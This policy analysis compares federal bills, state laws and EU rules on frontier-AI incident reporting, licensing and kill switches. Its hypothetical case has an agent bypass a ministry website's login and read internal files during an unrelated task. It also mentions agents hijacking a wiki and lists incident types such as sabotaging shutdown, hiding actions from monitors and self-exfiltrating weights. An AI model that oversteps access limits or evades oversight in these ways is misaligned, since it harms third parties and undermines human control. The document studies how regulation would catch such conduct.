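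California's law exempts companies with revenue of $500 million a year or less from its main duties. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would cover more start-ups. A company that had spent $3 billion on AI and earned $60 million over three years would count as large under the bill, but not if it had earned only $20 million.

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents and publish a report on each new model. Large developers would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year, register with the Under Secretary, and report catastrophic risks from their models, including from internal use. Unauthorised access to model weights would be a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt, and so would loss of control of a model. This would close the largest gap in the state laws. *Congress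 moves at tech pace* notes that the sponsors cut the reporting deadline from 15 days in an earlier draft to 72 hours.

Very large developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation that could access their unredacted records at any time. The bill would license these organisations rather than models. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an organisation's licence if the models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give verifiers a good reason to document problems, even when the developer is paying them.

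The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of each. Suppose a model would bring $40 billion in benefits but might cause a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. If the probability of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. If it is 5 in 1,000, the expected loss is $50 billion and the model fails. Nobody can currently estimate such probabilities precisely enough to tell these two cases apart, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions.

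The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

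These protections are much better than those Anthropic had in June, when it received a letter with no end date and no details of the danger. The bill would also make its emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might not have prevented the June order, because Commerce Secretary Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, and he could rely on export law again. The clause would conflict with the Kill Switch Act, which would give a similar power to a different department. To pass both bills, Congress would have to decide which secretary was in charge.

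The government could do little about a serious weakness that did not yet threaten a catastrophe. For example, a verifier might find that former contractors could still log in to an unreleased model. The verifier could recommend a fix, and the attorney general could seek a penalty if the developer had broken its own framework, but the Secretary could not order the developer to close the accounts. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies close such gaps earlier. A correction order would require the fix without taking the model away from its customers. The European Commission already has a similar power.

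The bill's other weaknesses are administrative. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* objects that the bill barely sets up the office, whose work would include licensing verifiers, reviewing confidential reports and helping the Secretary with emergency orders. The June draft, by comparison, would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its present budget, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

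Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November. Hashim and colleagues report that the revision would let the government block dangerous models but would not set binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though he and Trahan are still talking.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would give the government less power. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other federal agency could suspend one (Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). A judge would be a useful check on political pressure, but might need days to understand the evidence. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. On 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlined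 stronger legislation that would place evaluators inside companies and let officials block unsafe models (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*).

### Control before release: SAFE and MONITOR

Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of their bill on 19 November (Office of Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). A discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, followed about two weeks later. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

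The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Depending on the final wording, a company in Hugging Face's position might not have to prove that the developer was careless.

Its most unusual power is over the pace of development. CAISI could require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what goes into building a model, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. A limit on inputs such as computing power would be easier to enforce than a limit on capabilities, because officials can count chips, but different tests may give different results for how much a model has improved.

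The Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would begin after 18 months. If the bill became law in March 2027, they would apply from September 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 in two months, so companies could release several generations of models before the measures applied. But shortening the delay would achieve little unless Congress also funded a much larger CAISI, which has roughly 30 people. If it sent all of them to the six companies that signed the White House accord, each company would get five evaluators and nobody would be left to write the standards.

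Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he had called for independent monitors inside AI companies and a law covering all of them. His bill goes further by requiring approval before a developer can release an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would do the testing, as in the FRONTIER Act.

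The SAFE draft and the MONITOR Act differ most when the government does nothing. If a developer finishes a model in June but the agency is too busy to study the test results until August, a power to block would let the developer release the model in June unless the Secretary stopped it, while a licence requirement would make customers wait for the agency's approval. Hashim and colleagues still call SAFE the strongest of the new bills, because the government would do the testing itself and the bill would also cover internal use.

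Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing in 2025, before the 2026 incidents. Developers would have to submit powerful models to the Energy Department before selling them (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Other proposals would give the government more power. Representative Pramila Jayapal has published a framework under which an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress to operate, reapproved every ten years (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026)). The framework has not become a bill. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

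### Whether to license frontier models

Licensing would let the government act before anyone is hurt. Fines and lawsuits come afterwards, and no developer could compensate the victims of a catastrophe that killed thousands of people. Once a model's weights are public, a recall also comes too late. Licensing would also require the developer to produce evidence of safety, which is reasonable because the developer holds most of it. Without licensing, officials would have to show that a model is dangerous, possibly with only a few days to do so.

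A licence for release does not restrict internal use, however, and could lengthen the period when only the developer can use a model, because it could keep using the model while waiting for approval. If a developer finished a new model every four months and each review took 60 days, its best model would be available only to its own staff about half the time. A licensing law would therefore also need rules for internal use, like those in the SAFE draft.

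Delay also harms the public. A long review of Mythos Preview, for example, would have delayed fixes for the flaws that its first users found. Reason compares the kill switch bill to American drone regulation, which it says held back a commercial industry through years of approvals and paperwork. Frontier developers release products much faster than drone makers, so a slow agency could do more damage. A licensing law could reduce the harm by letting approved defenders use a model during the review.

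Officials could also use licensing to reward friends and punish critics. A company that loses a licence can usually demand reasons and go to court, but one whose application is left undecided has little to challenge. Congress could require a decision within, say, 45 days and treat a missed deadline as approval, but an understaffed agency might then let dangerous models through by default.

Politics has influenced release decisions even without a licensing law. The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI "voluntarily" limited the release of GPT-5.6 after seeing how the government treated Anthropic. It also argues that the administration formalised government approval of frontier models when it approved the wider launch in July. Trump's June order did not authorise licensing, so this approval had no statutory basis or appeal procedure. A law that required written reasons and allowed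 appeals would leave less room for political misuse than this kind of approval, but more than leaving release decisions to developers.

There is also little evidence about where to set the thresholds, and this problem is harder to fix. The bills measure models by computing power, training costs or expected harm, and nobody has shown that a particular score on a safety test separates safe models from dangerous ones. Even a fairly good test can produce many false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 500 models are dangerous, and that a test identifies 90% of the dangerous ones but also flags 10% of the harmless ones. It would miss one dangerous model and flag the other 9, along with 49 harmless ones. About five out of six models blocked because of the test would therefore be harmless.

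Regulators could accept many false alarms if each one delayed a model by only a few weeks and a missed danger could kill thousands of people. They could also give flagged models a second, more careful test before blocking them. But these figures make a permanent ban based on a single test hard to defend. Until tests improve, correction orders and short suspensions would be easier to justify than refusing a licence, because officials could lift them as the evidence changed.

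### From a three-year freeze to a federal floor

Much of the fighting in Congress has been over whether federal law should override state law (preemption). A December 2025 executive order and March 2026 White House recommendations called for a national AI policy framework, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. States continued to pass their own laws.

On 4 June Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. For three years, or longer if Congress renewed the provision, it would have overridden state laws on how developers build AI models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that states could still have regulated how people used AI and enforced general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. But California could not have required developers to publish summaries of their training data. According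 to Trahan's office, the draft would have "federalized" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

Supporters wanted to spare companies from following fifty different sets of rules. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, said that a patchwork of state laws would make it harder for American companies to compete while doing little for consumers. However, only three states have passed frontier safety laws, and they largely copied one another. A single federal rule would still save companies some paperwork, but not enough to justify replacing stronger protections with weaker ones.

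The sponsors split the draft into several bills and moved its safety rules to the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, that bill would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. In their summary, the sponsors named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets, although a state could have argued that a law it had already passed was not "new". This override would have been narrower than the June freeze, but it could have been permanent, since the summary includes no end date.

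Trahan's November revision would keep state laws that protect people better than the federal one and override weaker ones. Lieu is drafting a testing and audit bill that would also set minimum standards states could exceed, and has said he would reject a bill that bars states from going further than federal standards. According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three main frontier bills now overrides stronger state laws. Trahan published her revision about two weeks after Democrats won both houses of Congress, so her party had less reason to offer to override those laws in exchange for Republican votes.

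A federal floor would create some legal disputes, because a state law can be stronger in one respect and weaker in another. For example, New York's law and the FRONTIER Act both require reports within 72 hours, but New York's covers far fewer incidents. A court might compare the laws as a whole or clause by clause. Comparing them clause by clause would preserve more state protections, but companies would have to follow a mixture of federal and state duties.

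### Votes in the next Congress

Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Lieu wants to pass the Kill Switch Act before then, in the session after the election. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). Obernolte said in September that a combined AI package might reach the House floor in December, but the FRONTIER Act had not yet had a hearing when he spoke.

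Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so a bill backed by every Democrat would still need four Republicans. President Trump could then veto the bill. Congress can override a veto with 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House (Wiblin, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). That would take at least 11 Republican senators and, on the current count, up to 31 Republican representatives.

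AP reports that Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the AI industry and has encouraged it to police itself. His opposition would matter most for the SAFE and MONITOR proposals, which would give officials lasting control over releases. A licensing bill is unlikely to survive a veto unless many more Republicans support it. Wiblin thinks incident reporting, whistleblower protections and kill switches might win enough votes in both parties. He also suggests adding AI measures to must-pass bills, which presidents are usually more reluctant to veto.

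Democrats also have to agree among themselves. Some favour a special committee on AI, while incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own authority. The Kill Switch Act is before the Homeland Security Committee and the FRONTIER Act is before Energy and Commerce, so a dispute over which department should be able to shut down a model could also divide the two committees.

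## Two incidents tested against each set of rules

Two hypothetical incidents show how differently these rules treat a failure of access control. In both, the developer has annual revenue of $20 billion, sells models in Europe and New York, and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. Its models exceed every computing threshold. Both incidents happen after New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and day 0 is the day the developer discovers the incident.

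In the login incident, the developer offers a model with strong hacking capabilities only to approved customers. A contractor that grades the model's answers has 40 employees with logins, and one of them shares hers with five friends. They use the model for two weeks, mostly out of curiosity, until the developer notices logins from an unfamiliar city and closes the account. Nobody copies the weights or suffers any harm. The outsiders who used Claude Mythos Preview reportedly gained access in a similar way.

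In the website incident, the developer tests an agent built on an unreleased model. Staff ask it to find out what one region spends on road repairs. The agent gets past the login on a European transport ministry's website and reads internal files, but sees no personal data and damages nothing. The developer discovers the intrusion six weeks later while searching old logs. The case resembles the Medicare portal breach.

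No court or regulator appears to have ruled on incidents quite like these, so the answers in the second and third columns are inferred from the text of the rules. The last three columns show what would apply if the incident were reportable.

| Regime | Must the developer report the login incident? | Must it report the website incident? | To whom | By day | Maximum penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
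| California | No | No, unless the agent also deceived its developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 | $1 million per violation |
| New York | No | Same, and the model needs a link to the state | DIGIT | 3 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU | Probably not | Disputed | AI Office | 5 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | No | Probably not | Department of Homeland Security | 15 | $2 million a day |
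| Australia (planned) | Undecided | Undecided, but more likely | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

### The contractor's shared login

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident. This incident fits none of them, because the friends never accessed the model's weights, nobody was hurt and the model did not deceive its developer. The same is true under New York's rules.

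Both states still prohibit the developer from making materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. If it announced on day 30 that only vetted customers had ever used the model, it could face a penalty of up to $1 million, although it could lawfully have said nothing. It could also face a penalty if its safety framework had promised tighter control of contractors.

EU law is less clear. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) quotes the AI Act's definition of a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The login incident caused none of these harms. The guidance covers high-risk AI systems but not the separate reporting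 duty for the most capable models, so it gives the developer little help.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets the five-day deadline for "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks". Its glossary defines "including" as introducing an incomplete list, so a shared login could in principle count. But the deadline applies when the model's involvement led to the breach, and here an employee's carelessness led to it. The glossary also gives priority to the Act's own definitions, which require harm.

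The incident fits much better under the Code's definition of a near miss, "a situation in which a serious incident could have ...". However, the Code's reporting rules mention near misses only as background to a report on a serious incident, so the developer would not have to report this one. If the AI Office learned of the lapse, it might still treat poor control of contractors as a breach of the duty to protect the model, since Recital 115 of the EU AI Act lists unauthorised access among the dangers that developers should guard against.

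The four kinds of incident in the U.S. Congress's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) all depend on what the AI system does, such as sabotaging an instruction to shut down or hiding its actions from a monitor, so none covers people who misuse a login. The bill would still require the developer to be able to suspend accounts that risk "a violation of law or the terms of service". The developer would therefore have to be able to lock the five friends out, but would not have to tell Homeland Security about them.

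### The agent on the ministry's website

California's law counts unreleased models as frontier models, and its only exception for tests is in the deception clause. The website incident still falls outside the law because nobody was hurt and the agent deceived a website rather than the agent's own developer.

The answer could change if the agent had also disguised its requests as ordinary searches in the developer's logs. The exception would not help the developer, because it covers only tests designed to elicit deception, and this test was about road repairs. The state would still have to show that the behaviour demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". If the state showed this, the developer would have to report by day 15 in California.

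The deadline under the New York State Legislature's *Reporting* (2026) would be day 3, but the state might lack authority over the model. The law, as published by the New York State Senate, applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". A model that a company trained and tested in California and never sold may meet none of these conditions. If the agent had broken into a server in Albany, New York could argue that the model was operating there.

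Lawyers disagree about whether the EU rules apply. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the July breach probably fell outside the reporting duty because the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the same breach reportable but warns that future ones may not be. The website incident is a harder case for the Commission because it did not involve a model that OpenAI sells, whereas some of the agents in the July breach ran on one.

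Two texts support the Commission. Recital 115 calls for a report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident", which suggests the duty can begin before the model is sold. The Code also treats versions with different tools or safeguards as the same model. If the agent ran on an unfinished update of a model already on sale, the developer would struggle to call the update a separate research project.

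It is also unclear whether reading a ministry's internal files is serious enough to require a report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law does not make clear how severe an incident must be. It also reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal report on the "RubyGems" security incident. OpenAI did file a report after its agents hijacked a German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

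A careful developer would report by day 5 anyway. The Commission does not regard a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Failing to report could cost this developer up to $600 million if the duty applied. The first report would cover the dates, the victim, the chain of events and the developer's response, but the developer could analyze the root causes later. If it filed on day 5 and resolved the incident on day 40, it would owe an update by day 33 and a final report by day 100.

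The Kill Switch Act probably would not apply, because the model is unreleased and the agent was being tested. The road repairs task was not red-teaming, which the bill defines as adversarial testing in a controlled environment, but it might count as "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. The bill also describes loss of control as pursuing a goal that the developer or operator did not intend, whereas this agent pursued the goal it was given by means nobody intended. If staff had told it not to bypass logins, Homeland Security could argue that it disobeyed in a "high-stakes context", which the bill counts as loss of control.

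If the bill did apply and the developer did not report until day 100, its report would be 85 days late and the maximum penalty would be $170 million. California's maximum would still be $1 million if a court treated the missed report as one violation.

Australia has not published a bill. A law that closely followed its review's recommendation on misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents would cover the website incident but not the login incident.

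In the United States, the presidential task force's order to report safety incidents immediately might cover both incidents, but it is unclear what counts as a safety incident.

### How else a government might find out

All four reporting deadlines depend on what the developer knows, but outside researchers, not OpenAI's monitoring, discovered what its agents had done to the German wiki. Under the Code, developers should look for incidents in police reports, the press, social media and research papers as well as their own logs.

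Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to California and New York, but they are asked on the form to explain why the incident qualifies, and the transport ministry would have no good explanation.

The EU has an anonymous channel for people who work with developers of general-purpose models, including contractors, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). A colleague of the employee who shared her login could use it. The ministry could not use the AI Office's ordinary complaints tool, which does not cover these developers' duties, but it could write to the office.

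Developers sometimes volunteer information too. Foo reported that OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission on their July incidents before making them public. A developer has more reason to do this after a large breach that will become public anyway than after a small one that nobody else has noticed.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who decides on access | What the government is told | Who checks | What follows failure |
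|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | The developer, which must follow its own framework | Critical safety incidents; summaries of risk assessments for internal use | The attorney general, by investigating or suing; no routine tests | Fines |
| New York | Same | Same, plus ownership and contact details | DIGIT reviews what it receives; the attorney general can sue | Fines |
| EU | The developer, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Which models pose systemic risk; serious incidents; answers to formal questions | The AI Office, which can test models | Fines, correction orders, withdrawal |
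| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | The developer, until Homeland Security issues an order | Incidents that meet the bill's definition | Homeland Security, with subpoenas, and inspections after an order | Daily fines, suspension, shutdown |
| Australia (planned) | The developer, subject to compulsory security controls | Incidents, with the threshold undecided | The AI Safety Institute assesses models; a new regulator enforces the rules | "Significant" penalties, with the amounts undecided |

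Under the Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security could issue an emergency order only after determining that a covered incident had occurred. A narrow definition of an incident therefore limits what the department can do as well as what it learns, which makes the definition even more important than the table suggests. The department probably could not issue an order in either invented case.

Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the EU in the first year. He also thinks an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a company more than a fine.

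### Which limit creates the gap

Changing one fact at a time shows which part of each definition excludes an incident. If the five friends had also copied the model's weights, the developer would have to report to the AI Office by day 5. California and New York would still not require a report until the theft led to death or injury, because of how their laws define harm.

Now suppose the friends left the weights alone, but one of them used the hosted model to attack a clinic's computers and injured a patient. The EU would still require a report, probably by day 5. California and New York probably would not, because their clause on unauthorised access covers only access to weights, and their definition of catastrophe requires more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. A prosecutor could argue that the developer had lost control of the model, but that phrase more naturally describes a model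 escaping than someone using a leaked login.

The state laws treat unauthorised access as an incident only when it involves the model's weights. This is the most worrying gap for restricted releases, since a developer restricts a model like Mythos Preview because people can do harm with it even without access to the weights.

The rules give nearly the opposite result for the website incident. If the agent had disabled traffic signals and a driver had been injured, California would require a report by day 15, even though the model was unreleased and the agent was in a test. The Kill Switch Act might still exclude the incident as structured testing, and the EU's position would remain disputed. The gap in the state laws therefore comes from the harm requirement, while the gap in the EU rules and the bill comes mostly from how they treat tests and unreleased models.

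### The case for narrow definitions

The best reason to require reports only when harm has occurred is that officials would otherwise receive too many trivial ones. If 12 developers each had 3,000 contractors with logins, and 1% of those contractors shared a login each year, the state would receive 360 reports a year about shared logins alone, mostly because a colleague had forgotten a password. A death or injury is also easy to recognise, so a developer knows when it has to report.

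Legislators deliberately narrowed these definitions. California's amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that caused actual harm, according to a State Assembly analysis. New York's original law listed "unauthorized use of a frontier model" and critical failures of controls as incidents, according to the National Law Review. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that such events counted only if they suggested that the model could cause or had caused critical harm, so unauthorized use by five curious friends might not have qualified even under the original law. New York also reduced its maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports.

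Theft of weights deserves a stricter rule than unauthorized access to a hosted model, because a developer can close a login within minutes but can never recover stolen weights. Rules should still cover hosted access, because the developer cannot take back answers that outsiders have already received.

A state could close this gap without requiring a report on every shared password. It could require one only when unapproved people use a safety-restricted model for more than a day. Few models are restricted this way, and their developers have already judged them dangerous in the wrong hands.

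Excluding tests spares the most thorough developers from having to file the most reports, but this reason no longer applies once an agent enters somebody else's computer. The Kill Switch Act already defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so Congress could solve much of the problem by deleting "or other structured testing" wherever it appears. A test that reached a real ministry's website would then fall outside the exclusion, although the bill would still have to cover unreleased models.
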